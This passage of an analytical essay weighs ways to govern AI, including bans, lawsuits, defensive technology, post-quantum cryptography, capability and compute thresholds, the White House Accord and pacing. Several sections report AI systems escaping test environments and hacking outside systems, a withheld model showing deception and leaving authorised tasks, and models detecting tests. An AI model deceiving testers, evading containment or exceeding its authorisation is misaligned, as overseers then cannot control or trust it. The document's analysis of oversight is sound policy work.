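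People have restricted the creation of gene-edited babies while genetic tools have kept improving. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, halving every 14 months on average. As tools get cheaper, the number of people who could break the rule gradually grows, though so far hardly anyone has.

A ban can also slow the trend itself. Korzekwa notes that nuclear power stations were getting cheaper with experience until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number built. Costs then rose, which made new stations even less attractive. Banning the sale of new AI models might have a similar effect by cutting off the revenue that pays for chips. But Korzekwa is unsure how far this applies to AI, because a company could develop a dangerous model without selling it.

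None of the six cases combines a doubling time of months with large profits at every step and no good substitute. Success in those cases is therefore weak evidence that a ban on AI would work. The cases don't show that it would fail either, since nobody has tried a ban under those conditions.

### Trying to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the first signatories. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) also names Prince Harry and Steve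 Bannon. More than 134,000 people had signed by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The public seems sympathetic to delaying superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But signing an open letter takes little effort, and AI companies ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

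A ban on superintelligence is, on paper, fine-grained relinquishment, because the signatories would give up one kind of AI and keep the rest. But nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore also prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards it. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. An effective ban would probably require these measures, but they would make it a broad ban that covers a good deal of ordinary AI research. Kurzweil's objections would then apply again, including the loss of benefits.

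The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the common objection that a ban by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* replies that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium, though it accepts that there is currently little political room for one and that the means to verify it are lacking. Its argument is strongest if governments come to believe that they could not control a superintelligence even if they built it first, because countries have found it easiest to give up weapons that are as dangerous to their owner as to the enemy.

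Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for governments to act. On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

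Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents allegedly escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform. It also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs quote the companies' executives on the catastrophic harm their technology could do. This is an effective tactic, but if it works, executives may become less willing to talk about the risks in public.

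A lawsuit avoids some of the regulatory lag, because the law already exists and a judge can, within weeks, order a company to stop. But private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show they have lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is a danger to everyone. They also have to persuade a judge to decide a question that legislators have avoided. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny published its report the next day. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, and a court in San Francisco has no practical way to stop a laboratory in Beijing.

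## Developing defences first

Even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology from arriving, people may be able to have a defence ready when it does. Kurzweil's model was the response to computer viruses, which defenders have mostly kept in check. He stressed that they did so in an almost unregulated industry.

Computer viruses are unusually easy to defend against. An antivirus company that catches one copy can work out how it operates and send a fix to millions of machines within hours, at almost no cost per machine. Most victims can restore their files from a backup. Defenders can therefore start work after an attack. Defences against an engineered germ have to be developed beforehand, because a vaccine needs trials, factories and people to inject it, and deaths in the meantime can't be reversed.

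### Changing the order of arrival

Nick Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, so that the protective ones come first. In biology, Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and as little as possible on weapons. The strategy doesn't always favour caution. He suggested developing superintelligent AI before advanced nanotechnology, because the AI could help defend against nanobots.

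Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research more or less stops. Even if that is true, people can still influence the order in which they obtain them. Vaccines, for example, could have come before long sea voyages, and that could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

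Some protective technologies modify the dangerous technology, like the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others reduce the harm without changing the technology, as a vaccine does, or replace it, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs. Sandberg warns that safety features added late often work badly. The American military, for example, resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.

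He also points out that defences have an advantage over bans, because a defence may need only one sensible funder, while a ban needs everyone to get it right. Suppose ten laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. If ten funders, also deciding independently, each have a 70% chance of wrongly rejecting a useful defence, there is still a 97% chance that at least one pays for it.

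Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a programme in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls it "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to choose which kinds to speed up. The kinds he favours include protection against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation, and infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster.

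Buterin prefers defences that don't require a powerful authority. Better ventilation protects everyone in a building from infection without surveillance, whereas Bostrom's "freedom tag" relies on watching everyone. This preference makes Buterin's programme much more attractive politically, but it rules out some defences that might be necessary.

### From a danger to a working defence

Sandberg's clearest example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could break the main methods of exchanging secret keys online. Nobody had built such a computer, so defenders had decades of warning.

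Most dangers can't be proved in advance. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish research on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when the growth of an existing misuse can be extrapolated from a smooth trend.

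Defenders then have to find a technology that reduces the danger. Sandberg advises looking for one that acts directly on the problem, improves on an existing technology, and has effects people can measure without arguing about values. Encryption meets all three conditions. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited cryptographers to submit replacements based on different mathematics, and rivals spent years trying to break the submissions. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, 30 years after Shor's proof.

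Someone also has to fund these defences. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety to enjoy the benefits of science. Companies supply the safety that customers notice, such as working car brakes. They have much less reason to prevent a pandemic, because most of the people they would save are not their customers. Governments or philanthropists therefore have to fund many of the most valuable defences. Sandberg thinks funding defences is politically easier than a ban, since researchers resist losing money but welcome new grants.

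The last step is to install the defence everywhere it is needed, and encryption has an especially strict deadline. An adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once a way to break the code appears. The data is safe only if

years needed to switch + years the data must stay secret < years until attackers can break the code

If a hospital needs four years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption and its records must stay private for 20, it should start at least 24 years before a quantum computer can break its current encryption. Defenders could wait 30 years for standards because quantum computers were improving slowly, but they have had less time to prepare for AI.

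### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. No production system depended on HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and may have prevented some. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the internet was already moving to new methods (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception in case AI defeated all the new methods too.

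The next discovery affected cryptography already in use. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

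The US National Security Agency (NSA) had already urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat. The agency estimates that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

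Differential technological development worked about as well here as anyone could hope, but luck played a large part. Cryptographers designed the new standards to resist quantum computers, and the standards happen to avoid the weaknesses that AI found because they use different mathematics. If AI had become this good at codebreaking in 2016, no tested replacement would have been ready.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long, since two companies have already found such weaknesses separately. If open models lag by six to seven months in codebreaking, as they do in cybersecurity generally, others could find the weaknesses within about a year. That estimate includes some extra time because the companies used unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI should have switched by then, but many others won't have. US government deadlines for high-value systems are 2030 for exchanging keys and 2031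 for digital signatures, with the rest due by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The delay in switching may matter less than it seems, because the British agency doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that officials and academic cryptographers left the public to guess which systems were at risk. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, who had received a private briefing. He advised people to assume that the two most common kinds of public-key encryption were affected. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed switch, which would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline.

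If the NSA named the algorithms, owners would know what to replace first, but attackers would also know where to look. Withholding the names gave less protection than intended, because one outside expert inferred a likely target from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to remove. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own spying. There is no public evidence that it did, but an agency that both breaks codes and protects them has a conflict of interest when it advises on disclosure.

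The new standards may not last either. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them. The attack doesn't break them in practice, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon the one used for exchanging keys. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in both over the long run. Organisations therefore need to install the best encryption available today and be able to replace it quickly.

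Although the companies funded the discovery, everyone who uses old equipment will have to pay for the defence. In their joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies told companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare that they were responsible for keeping their services secure. A security executive quoted by Otto expects the switch to be hardest for those without the money or staff. People whose phones and browsers update automatically will get the protection without doing anything.

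### When word gets out first

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show what can happen when a secret leaks before the defence is ready. PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in. Researchers had found them with the help of AI.

PHP's developers scheduled a fix for 21 October, but word got out early. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, describes a request that resembled an attack and reached the company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October, according to Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Many website owners took their sites offline until they could update, because one of PHP's core developers had warned that nothing else would fully protect them.

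Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found real attacks but no mass attacks. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted. The mild outcome can't settle that question, because we would expect it whether the danger was exaggerated or the emergency response worked.

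A leak is much less dangerous when the fix is quick to install. A hosting company can update PHP on thousands of servers in a day, so the flaw had to stay secret only until the developers finished the fix. Replacing encryption takes years, and some older equipment can't use the new encryption at all. If the methods behind the December discovery leaked, taking systems offline for a day would not help.

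### Does better AI help attackers or defenders?

Kurzweil expects AI to greatly improve defences, even though the same AI could carry out attacks. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs", meaning harmful techniques from useful ones. If that is generally true, it is impossible to fund only the protective uses of a technology, and the strategy of developing defences first depends on who gets to use the technology first.

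In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to strengthen their cyber defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories expected AI companies to keep building models that were good at both attack and defence (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). So some of the companies giving the warning were also creating the danger, although they can give defenders a head start by testing models before release. AI-assisted attacks have risen since the warning.

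Attackers have the advantage of needing only one gap. If a company has 1,000 possible entry points and each is 99.9% likely to be secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 37%. But defenders can put further barriers behind each entry point. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of intruders together let through one in 1,000.

Defenders can also fix a flaw permanently. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that more effort on both sides may therefore help attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a program has V flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share f of them, and a share u of systems install every fix. The average number of flaws an attacker can use against a system is

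V × f × (1 − f × u)

With 100 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every system installs the fixes | Usable flaws if 80% of systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 |

AI that finds nearly every flaw makes software much safer if everyone installs the fixes. If a fifth of systems never get them, most of that benefit disappears, and the owners of those systems are worse off than before anyone had the AI. The formula assumes a fixed stock of flaws and immediate fixes, so it overstates the defenders' advantage wherever new code keeps adding flaws. But it also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

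### Slow defences and missing ones

Physical defences take longer than software updates. In January 2020 Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it in December, and about a year later half of the world's people had completed a course of any coronavirus vaccine. AI could shorten the design stage to minutes, but that would save only days out of roughly two years.

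Buterin's preferred answer is to install defences that work against almost any germ, such as air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. The slow work of installing them can start now because nobody has to know what the next pathogen will be. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he adds that if the best AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-best could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a good reply to scenarios in which only the attacker's technology advances. But someone would still have to give the second-best AI that job, pay for the lamps and get permission to install them before the attack.

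There may be no defence against some dangers. Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" for a simple, cheap method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something counts as one often depends on the circumstances, since a germ that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. He also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. One example, which he calls logically possible but implausible, is an easy way to create a large black hole on Earth. He finds some forms of grey goo more plausible. He thinks the only protection against a dominant recipe might be to suppress the research that leads to it.

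That limits what supplying more safety can achieve, but it isn't a reason to neglect dangers that do have defences. Governments can fund vaccines without knowing whether a dominant recipe exists, because the vaccines would be useful either way. It is harder to decide when to stop looking for a defence and try to prevent the technology instead, because failing to find a defence doesn't prove that none exists.

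For AI that acts against its makers, Sandberg thinks the best defence is to develop, before AI becomes very powerful, a way to make it want to behave safely. But he expects differential development to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and AI is the most general. Better control also makes AI more useful to customers, which brings in money for the next model. Research on controlling AI can therefore speed up the AI development it is supposed to stay ahead of.

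Buterin doesn't rely on defences alone either. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed making those who build and use AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to give defences time to catch up.

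## Safety tests and rules that tighten as capability grows

Most laws take effect on a date that legislators chose years earlier, which works badly for a technology whose abilities can grow tenfold in a year. A rule can instead take effect when a model reaches a certain capability. Such a rule imposes little burden if progress is slower than expected and applies sooner if progress is faster.

### From a threshold to a blocked release

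The process starts with a named danger, such as help with making biological weapons. A company or a government decides how capable a model would have to be for the danger to become serious, and testers check each new model against that threshold. A model below the threshold can go on sale with ordinary safeguards. If a model crosses it, the developer has to add stronger safeguards or hold the model back.

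Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters against questions about biological weapons and tighter protection for the model's weights. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon, but the company could no longer rule it out. A framework's strictness therefore depends heavily on whether the developer treats an unclear result as a pass or a fail.

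The threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level. Suppose a company tests its models every m months, needs s months to prepare stronger safeguards, and sees capability double every d months. Between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready, capability can grow by a factor of

2^((m + s)/d)

If a company tests every six months and needs three months to prepare, a model's abilities can grow for nine months before the company is ready. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, they would grow by a factor of 5.7, so the company should set its threshold at less than a fifth of the dangerous level. At a doubling time of seven months, two-fifths would be low enough. These figures assume that the dangerous ability grows as smoothly as METR's time horizons, and the ability to design a pathogen may not.

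### The model OpenAI held back

Company tests have stopped at least one major release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

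OpenAI gave up a product while competing with rivals, which many sceptics would not have predicted. But customers had a newer model within weeks, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a year's delay. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Since April 2025, its published framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

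The same company had apparently been less careful a few months earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A voluntary framework depends on executives choosing to follow it, since outsiders cannot enforce it.

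### Testing models like aircraft

Under Amodei's June 2026 proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release only over those four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models' weights, hire people to try to break into their systems, and report serious incidents promptly.

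The short list protects companies from a government that wants to punish a model for its political opinions. But the four tests leave out some dangers, including one from Amodei's January essay, that a dictator or a company could use AI to seize power. That danger depends mostly on who controls the model, though, and no test of the model can reveal that.

Amodei draws a comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Flying is extremely safe, but aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes. An approved aircraft design can also stay in service for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. If tests took three months and capability grew at METR's doubling time, the longest tasks that customers' models could manage would always be only 56% as long as those the newest models could. Customers'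 models would still improve at the same rate, but three months later.

The FAA also shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the companies it regulates. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. AI regulators would be more tempted to delegate, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them.

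Others besides Amodei were proposing rules in June. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Congress has not agreed on AI rules since. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technological advances and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI.

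### Why compute thresholds erode

Nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested, so lawmakers need another way to decide which models to test. They have mostly chosen training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then test it and reduce the risks. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require any model to pass a test.

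A fixed compute threshold gradually stops matching the capability it was meant to catch. If efficiency grows e-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k after

t = log k / log e

years. At threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. Estimates of efficiency growth vary widely, and the date varies with them:

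| Yearly growth in efficiency | Years until a 10²⁶ capability needs only 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 |

Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, twice the EU's threshold. After three years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, a developer could match it with about 7 × 10²³ operations, well below the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or give a trained model more computing time per question. A model's training compute doesn't fully reflect the capability gained in either way.

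A fixed compute threshold will not work for long, and whether regulators should lower or raise it depends on the danger. They should lower it for a known danger, such as the ability to design a pathogen, as models need less compute to gain that ability. If they are worried about unknown abilities in the most powerful models yet, they should raise it as the frontier moves, or they will spend their time on models that millions of people already use safely. Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold that tracked the frontier would have to rise tenfold every 17 months.

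Some laws allow for this. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state department can only recommend changes, which legislators must then pass. The draft treaty on superintelligence discussed earlier would allow faster changes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, says that a technical body would update the thresholds and its director could make emergency changes lasting up to thirty days. This power would be useful after a sudden gain in efficiency, but it would give one official great control over an industry.

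### The White House Accord

The United States government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes a June 2026 order whose language the administration had softened since an earlier draft. In August the government and the leading AI companies met to settle a voluntary framework for frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy about its secrecy. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework, which it described as a confidential process that gave the government priority access to models. It makes sense to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train models to answer them, but the rules about who must take the test should be public.

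The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public. Trump posted it on his social network, Truth Social, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

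The text itself takes up one page and bears the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
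- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it leaves open whether the measures should eventually become law.

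The weakest part is that auditors would assess whether a company's controls work as intended rather than whether its models are safe, so a company with undemanding controls could pass easily. None of the four layers sets a level of capability at which a company has to hold a model back.

The accord also carries no penalty. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Trump said he was relying on the companies because models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. That is true at present, but it is a better reason to train more outsiders than to do without them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

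Companies may also have promised little that they weren't already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the best AI companies already had controls like those in the first layer. Such controls don't always work. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it as a start, but Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the end of the work, according to Basu. The signatories and part of the administration evidently disagree about whether anything should come next.

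Auditors have complained too. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. Another auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that careful firms need rules to stop careless ones from undercutting them. Both auditors would benefit from strict entry requirements, but the worry is reasonable, since a company that can choose any auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one.

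In early December the task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines. Companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They will apparently choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still calls the accord "nonbinding". But journalists can easily notice a missed deadline, which makes the accord harder to ignore than a general promise.

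### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who tests a finished model for two weeks can learn a good deal about what it can do, but would find it much harder to learn how employees use it, what warnings they have raised, or whether the company repeated a failed test until it got a pass. Embedded evaluators could find out all of this and could also watch a model during training, when there is still time to change it. A company could satisfy the accord's third layer by using embedded evaluators, but an occasional audit would also be enough.

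Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent of companies that could hire them at much higher pay. They might also find problems without getting them fixed in time, as has happened in bank supervision, the model for the idea. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, American supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had seen its poor risk management but had not made it change quickly enough. Embedded evaluators would need the backing of a regulator that could stop a training run or a release, and somebody would have to decide in advance which findings justify that.

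### Rules that update themselves

A legislature can give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless legislators renew it. With a two-year limit, the time horizons METR measures would still grow about a hundredfold between reviews, but legislators would at least have to reconsider the law. They may fail to agree, however, as happened with the American ban on assault weapons, which lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. While Congress is deadlocked on AI, an expiry date might just abolish the rule.

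A regulatory sandbox lets a few companies test a new product under supervision, with some normal rules suspended, so that officials can learn before they write permanent ones. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and many countries have copied it. Sandboxes suit products whose failures are small and reversible, such as an AI system that schedules hospital appointments. They are much less useful for a model that might escape from its developer, because the trial itself could cause the harm officials want to prevent.

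Amodei also suggests private regulators, an approach known as "regulatory markets". The government would set the standards, license private organisations to test models against them, and inspect those organisations. Private regulators could pay higher salaries than a ministry and replace an outdated test in a week. But if companies choose and pay their own regulator, they may pick the most lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. A government could avoid this by assigning a regulator to each company and paying for the work with a tax on the industry.

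All of these arrangements need officials who understand the technology. *Radical Optionality* (April 2026) recommends that governments hire experts, collect information and prepare legal powers before they need them, without yet deciding how strict to be. This is a good answer to the Collingridge dilemma, because the preparations are cheap and a government can leave the powers unused if the danger never comes. People who distrust the government will worry that it will use them anyway.

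IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. If CAISI paid the $400,000 that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, $84 million would cover 210 people and leave nothing for computing. The sum is tiny compared with what AI companies spend. An agency that can't test a model within a few weeks will be under pressure to let it through before the tests are finished.

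### What tests can miss

Tests become less informative as models improve. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of biological knowledge, the test no longer separates a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Evaluators then need a harder test, and building one with week-long tasks takes a lot of expert time.

A model can pass every safety test and still misbehave in use. If it misbehaves with probability p, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 clean tests, the model could still plausibly misbehave once in 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 times a day if customers give it a million tasks a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean tests, which is feasible for short questions but extremely expensive for long projects.

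The calculation also depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars fully controlled emissions only when it detected an emissions test. Testers can make tests more realistic, but more capable models will probably also get better at detecting them.

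Companies reasonably want a deadline for the regulator's decision, but the law then has to settle what happens if the regulator misses it. Under an American law of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not objected within 90 days, so an overworked agency let chemicals through by doing nothing. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a decision on each chemical, and many reviews then missed the deadline. With AI, the first rule would let untested models through, while the second would delay harmless ones whenever the regulator was short of staff.

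A rule about releases also cannot prevent harm that models do while companies are still testing them. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents too.

Strict release rules could widen this gap. A company that expects its best model to fail the tests could keep it in-house and use it for AI research, which may be its most valuable use. California has partly anticipated this by requiring the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and IFP wants Congress to require openness about automated AI research. A stronger rule would require tests before employees could use a new model. To enforce that, the government would need people inside the company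 who could see when that use began.

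## Speed limits on AI development

Even with strict safety tests, companies can build the next model before anyone understands the last one. Pacing, or slowing AI development without stopping it, would give safety researchers more time to catch up. The leading AI companies only took up the idea in 2026, three years after campaigners first asked them to pause.

### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause, which AI companies ignored. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" at the time, because nobody knew what to do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying how to align them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that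 researchers can examine, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

He is probably right about the experiments, but legislatures could have used the time to write laws. Companies could have used it to guard their models better, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying a training run now.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from slowing down on its own, dropping a pledge to pause development if its models' capability far outstripped safety research. An executive explained, Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June the company said that a credible slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together and check on one another. Quartz (2026) quotes its warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Scientific American's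 *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and added that Elon Musk would never slow down. By September Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan, as Karpf notes, though a favourable response does not commit him to anything.

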